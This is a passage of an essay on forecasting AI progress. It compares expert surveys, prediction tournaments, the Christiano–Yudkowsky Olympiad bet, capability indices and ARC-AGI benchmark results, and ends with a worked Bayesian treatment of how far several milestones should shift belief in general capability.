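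Shannon's list of uses for chess research fits fairly well with the view that methods from games carry over best to tasks a computer can score. He hoped that chess would help with designing circuits, and Google's AlphaChip arranges the parts of a chip, where a computer can calculate how good a layout is. AlphaChip learns by trial and error but without AlphaGo's tree search, and other chip designers have disputed how much it improves on older methods. Shannon also hoped for progress in translation, which has no exact check, and that progress came mainly from networks trained on human text.

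Todd (2026), in *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress*, replies that people confuse being worse at a task with improving slowly at it. He considers verifiability a matter of degree. On a test of realistic legal work, GPT-5.4 completed no tasks in March 2026, and GPT-6.2 completed about 16% in November. He also extends the trend on a test of philosophical argument and expects models to match experts' scores in the first half of 2028. His examples are good evidence that progress doesn't stop where automatic checking does. They are weaker evidence about speed, because each test still needs an agreed way of scoring answers, and the most open-ended work has none.

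Both sides could be right about the present, because performance on open-ended tasks can rise quickly while the gap grows. They disagree more clearly about the delay. Todd thinks AI is only a couple of years behind on tasks that are hard to verify. If the gap is growing in the way that matters for forecasts, that delay should lengthen, and a forecaster could measure it by recording when models reach the same level of human skill on each kind of task.

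## Whether many milestones judge progress better than one

Success at chess misled people who took it as a measure of machine intelligence as a whole. An obvious remedy is to track many achievements, so that a machine gets credit only for the tasks it can do. Since 2016, researchers have been forecasting when machines will be able to do each task on a list, and some of those dates can now be checked.

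### Surveys with lists of tasks

In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) asked researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences when AI would manage each of 32 tasks, from folding laundry to writing a bestseller. Of the 1,634 researchers they contacted, 352 responded. About 740 answered a repeat survey in 2022. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 survey with 2,778 respondents and 39 tasks. Each respondent saw only a few tasks, so the estimated date for each task comes from far fewer answers, between 24 and 52 in the first survey, in 2016, and about 250 in 2023.

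Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, graded the first two surveys as of 2023. The table gives some of the results.

| Task | 2016 forecast | 2022 forecast | Achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Write simple algorithms in Python | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Write a good high-school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Beat the best players of Angry Birds, a video game | 2020 | 2024 | not by 2023 |
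| Fold laundry as well as a shop assistant | 2021–22 | 2027 | not by 2023 |

By Alexander's count, the 2016 panel predicted six milestones too early and six too late. The 2022 panel was too late on all nine that AI had reached, including some it had reached before the panel answered. The panel predicted the poker milestone for 2027, although a program had beaten leading professionals three years before the survey. ChatGPT came out about three months after the survey and passed five more milestones, which the panel had expected to take four to ten years.

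Alexander suspects that many respondents pick a number of years that sounds reasonable, such as six for something fairly hard, and would pick the same number whenever they were asked. Between 2016 and 2022 the typical forecast date moved three years later. It would have moved six years if people always gave the same number, and not at all if they had a fixed date in mind and learned nothing new. If Alexander is right, the 2016 panel was partly lucky that Grace and colleagues asked when they did. The 32 dates would also not be 32 separate tests of the panel's judgement, because one habit of answering could make most of them wrong together.

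The largest error so far is in mathematics. In 2023 the panel gave AI an even chance of solving a long-standing open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, by about 2050. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the model GPT-5.6 Sol had proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a question about networks open since the 1970s, by July 2026. That autumn the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a Millennium Prize problem. The survey item required a solution without further human input, so Alpöge's involvement may disqualify the second proof. Even so, the forecast was more than 20 years too late.

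### What the surveys asked about Go

In the 2016 survey, experts expected AI to beat the best Go players in 2027 while "training only on as many games as the best Go players have played". Grace and colleagues ran the survey in May and June 2016, after AlphaGo had beaten Lee Sedol. As a guide, they told respondents that Lee had probably played 50,000 games in his life and AlphaGo a hundred million against itself. People often cite the forecast without the limit on training, and so attribute a more embarrassing error to the experts, that of predicting for 2027 something AlphaGo had already done.

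Forty-two people answered, and the combined forecast was 17.6 years, or about 2034. Alexander gives the middle of 2024 for the same item. The difference probably comes from how each combined the answers. Grace and colleagues averaged the respondents' probabilities for each year, so a few very late answers can make the combined date later. The 2027 date in the paper's abstract is for driving a truck, not for this item.

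Neither AlphaGo nor AlphaGo Zero met this condition. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million practice games, about a hundred times Lee's total. The item measures something close to intelligence as Chollet defines it, because it limits experience as well as requiring skill. The forecast was reasonable as a prediction about efficient learning, but it looked foolish once people left out the limit and treated it as a prediction about winning.

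### How wording moved the dates

The surveys also asked about human-level AI in two ways. Some respondents estimated when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others estimated when machines could take over every occupation by that same standard. An occupation is a set of tasks, so the two dates should be close.

| Survey | Even chance, every task | Even chance, every occupation | Gap in years |
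|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |

A smaller change in wording also affected the forecasts. In 2023 half the respondents named the year by which they thought the chance would reach 50%, and their combined answer was 17 years away. The other half gave a probability for each of several fixed years, and their answers implied 34 years. Grace and colleagues do not know which form is more accurate, so they average the two. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports a survey from late 2019, gives 2060 for the slightly easier standard of "every or almost every" task that people do now.

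These gaps are larger than most of the errors in the forecasts of a chess champion. The chess forecasters had a definite event in mind, but few people have thought hard about when the last occupation will be automated, so their answers can depend heavily on how the question is framed. Framing should matter less for short, concrete items on a list, but the list doesn't establish how many of them amount to human-level AI.

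### Forecasts that someone has scored

In 2019 Open Philanthropy paid Metaculus to run a prize tournament on AI progress. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, scored the 69 of its 111 questions that had clear answers by June 2023. A forecaster who considered every value in the allowed range equally likely would have scored zero. The Metaculus forecast averaged 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all such questions on the site. The forecast was too low for scores on benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI systems, and too high for computing power and the number of research papers. Prieto notes that most of the questions closed before or soon after ChatGPT appeared, and that some had little to do with AI, such as one about the power of supercomputers that mainly run physical simulations.

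Epoch AI reviewed a survey in which 421 people forecast the best benchmark scores at the end of 2025, about a year ahead. Most respondents followed AI closely and expected human-level AI within 15 years.

| Benchmark | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; a human expert scores 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software faults) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
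| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

This is a good record for a year of fast progress. The same people were less accurate in predicting effects outside the laboratory. They expected three leading AI companies to reach combined yearly revenue of $16 billion, but the figure was $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to call technology the country's most important problem, about three times the actual share.

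Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted benchmark results about as accurately as those who expected it later. Scoring the forecasts therefore shows who understands the benchmarks, but not who is right about general capability. Two people can agree on next year's scores and still disagree about what the scores mean, as McCarthy and Levy's contemporaries did about chess.

### Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad

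The nearest modern counterpart of the 1968 wager is a public disagreement between Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who both research the risks of advanced AI. Christiano expected AI to improve fairly smoothly, with many visible steps, while Yudkowsky expected more abrupt jumps. In November 2021 they looked for a near-term event for which their views led to different odds, and chose whether an AI would be able to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano put the probability at less than 8% and Yudkowsky at least 16%.

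Yudkowsky and Christiano staked their reputations, not money. Even-money terms like Levy's would not have worked, because Yudkowsky gave the event only a 16% chance and would not have bet on it at even odds. They could have bet at odds between their two estimates, with Yudkowsky putting up $12 against Christiano's $88. By his own estimate, Yudkowsky would then gain an average of 0.16 × 88 − 0.84 × 12 = $4. Christiano, who gave the event an 8% chance, would by his estimate gain an average of 0.92 × 12 − 0.08 × 88 = $4.

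In July 2025, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points out of 42, exactly enough for gold. Yudkowsky had given this at least twice the probability that Christiano had. Someone who had trusted the two equally should now favour Yudkowsky by 2 to 1. If no system had won gold, that person would have moved only from 50% to 52% in Christiano's favour, since both men had thought that outcome likely.

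Different terms could have reversed the verdict. The IMO Grand Challenge, which inspired the question, required developers to release their program publicly before the exam. Yudkowsky had said in advance that this requirement might hide a real capability, and neither of the 2025 systems met it. Christiano had also given an AI less than a 4% chance of solving the hardest problem, normally the sixth, and neither system solved it.

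The result is weaker evidence about the larger argument. DeepMind's systems had come within a point of gold in 2024, so the last step was fairly gradual, as Christiano's view would suggest. Yudkowsky's forecast was better, but a single event forecast four years ahead could not decide between two general accounts of how AI improves.

### Combining benchmarks in one number

An index avoids depending on any one test. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, introduced in 2025, combines dozens of benchmarks by a method much like Elo ratings, except that models play against tests instead of each other. Each model has a capability C, each benchmark has a difficulty D, and a slope a describes how quickly scores on that benchmark rise:

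Expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

With a slope of 0.1, two models with capabilities of 170 and 190 score 95% and 99% on a benchmark of difficulty 140, which hardly separates them. On one of difficulty 180, they score 27% and 73%. Harder tests can therefore replace easier ones once models score near the maximum, much as handicap stones in Go make the game harder for the stronger player. Models that have taken both tests link the old scores to the new. GPT-6 Astra led this index in Lee's 2026 report.

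The fitting procedure sets each benchmark's weight, but people still choose the benchmarks. The 2016 survey shows how much that choice can matter. Eight of its 32 tasks involved playing games or explaining moves in them, and three required a robot. Counting milestones equally would have given games a quarter of the total and physical work about a tenth, far from their shares of what people do. An index built mainly from tests in mathematics, programming and written questions is also unrepresentative. It also assumes that one number describes a model well, which would be a poor assumption for Deep Blue, with a superb result on one test and zero on the others.

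### Puzzles meant to resist preparation

Chollet responded by choosing tests that developers could not prepare for. In the first two versions of ARC, now called ARC-AGI, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, infers the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. In ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, the solver plays unfamiliar games without being told the rules or the aim. A perfect score requires finishing every level in no more moves than a typical first-time human player takes.

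Both current versions of ARC-AGI challenged machines for less time than chess did. The best entry in the 2025 competition scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, December 2026) reported that Yi-Chia Chen had won with 91.25% and that four teams had passed 85%. On ARC-AGI-3, the best model scored 0.51% at launch, according to *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The table shows later scores.

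| Model | Date (2026) | Standard setup | With the company's adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | 81.2% | – |

In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it selects. An adapter also preserves the model's earlier reasoning and condenses long histories. OpenAI found in July that two such settings tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score. The standard setup makes comparisons between companies fairer, but an adapter is closer to how people would use the model. A forecast that GPT-6.2 Astra would pass 90% by the end of 2026 could be right for one setup and wrong for the other.

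This progress is evidence that these systems can adapt to unfamiliar games, which Deep Blue could not do. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model used fewer moves than the median human on 96% of levels and worked out compact rules for each game as it played. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes a competition system that learned each hidden game only by testing guesses and keeping files of what it had confirmed, without changing its network.

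But a hidden puzzle can still be of a familiar type. ARC Prize (2025) found signs that models had learned from ARC data, because they used the right colours for the grids' code numbers without being told the code. Frieder's system also used weights from earlier training on the same kinds of task, and Frieder credits its result to many separate design choices. Faisal mentions a network trained from scratch with only 76 million weights, thousands of times smaller than a leading language model, that scored 35.7% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. The competition's winner had scored 24% a year before, on a different set of puzzles. Nobody would call a network this small generally intelligent, so a system can reach a moderate score on this test, too, without general intelligence.

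ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027 to test whether machines can create new ideas. It says the series measures the "residual gap" between current AI and a system that learns any skill as efficiently as a person. Replacing the tests is therefore part of the plan, not a retreat from an earlier claim. A series that keeps moving to tasks machines still do badly is useful for finding weaknesses, but it cannot show when machines reach general intelligence unless its designers eventually can't think of another test.

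### General relativity from the knowledge of 1911

Demis Hassabis has proposed a single, much harder test of invention. Developers would train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could arrive at general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915. A success would be remarkable, but it might not show general intelligence, because the proposal may repeat the no-shortcut premise that failed in chess.

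The proposal improves on chess in one respect, because Einstein had to decide what the problem was, whereas chess comes with fixed rules and a definite goal. How much of that work the machine would have to do depends on the set-up. By 1911 Einstein had already published the idea that gravity and acceleration are locally equivalent, mathematicians had worked out the geometry of curved spaces, and astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit did not quite fit Newton's theory. If the developers asked for equations that joined these pieces together, they would have done some of Einstein's work. They also know the answer, and could stop the search or adjust the training when the output began to look right. A failure would also be hard to interpret, since too little text from before 1911 may survive to train a strong model, and almost no human physicist would have passed.

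The 2023 survey gives a reason for caution. Its panel expected AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics in about 2050, three years after machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. In effect, the panel treated such a proof as at least as hard as all other tasks. The proofs arrived in 2026, when the same family of models still played chess at club level. Physics may turn out differently, because a theory must fit the world as well as follow from axioms. But the fact that only a genius has done something is still as weak an argument about machines as it was in 1958.

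### How far several milestones should move a belief

Extending the earlier calculation for a single chess victory shows when a list of milestones helps. Someone again gives a new system a 10% chance of being generally capable, meaning it could learn most office jobs about as quickly as a person. If a generally capable system would pass a certain milestone 80% of the time and any other system 40% of the time, passing raises the 10% to 18%, as before.

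Suppose the system passes three such milestones. If they are independent, each success is as much evidence as it would be alone. More often they are correlated, since a system that passes one programming test will probably pass the next. In the last row of the table, a generally capable system that has passed the first milestone passes the second 90% of the time, and one that has passed both passes the third 95% of the time. For other systems these figures are 80% and 90%.

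| Milestones passed | Chance if generally capable | Chance if not | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.80 | 0.40 | 18% |
| Three, independent | 0.80³ = 0.51 | 0.40³ = 0.064 | 47% |
| Three, correlated | 0.80 × 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.68 | 0.40 × 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.29 | 21% |

Three correlated milestones measure progress little better than one. Epoch AI notes that scores on its five benchmarks for 2025 are correlated, perhaps because they all reflect one underlying capability. If that capability is general, the correlation is a discovery about AI, but if the correlation comes from companies concentrating on code and mathematics, the benchmarks are redundant. The scores alone can't distinguish between these explanations, but a test of a quite different kind of work could.

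Failures are also informative, and a list of milestones records them, unlike a single celebrated victory. A system that passes two of the independent milestones but fails the third ends at 13%, barely above where it started.

One milestone can still outweigh three if few narrow systems would pass it. If a narrow system's chance of passing is 5% instead of 40%, a single success raises the belief from 10% to 64%, more than three independent successes did. But someone has to estimate the 5% before anyone has looked seriously for a shortcut. Newell, Shaw and Simon would presumably have given a low figure for chess.
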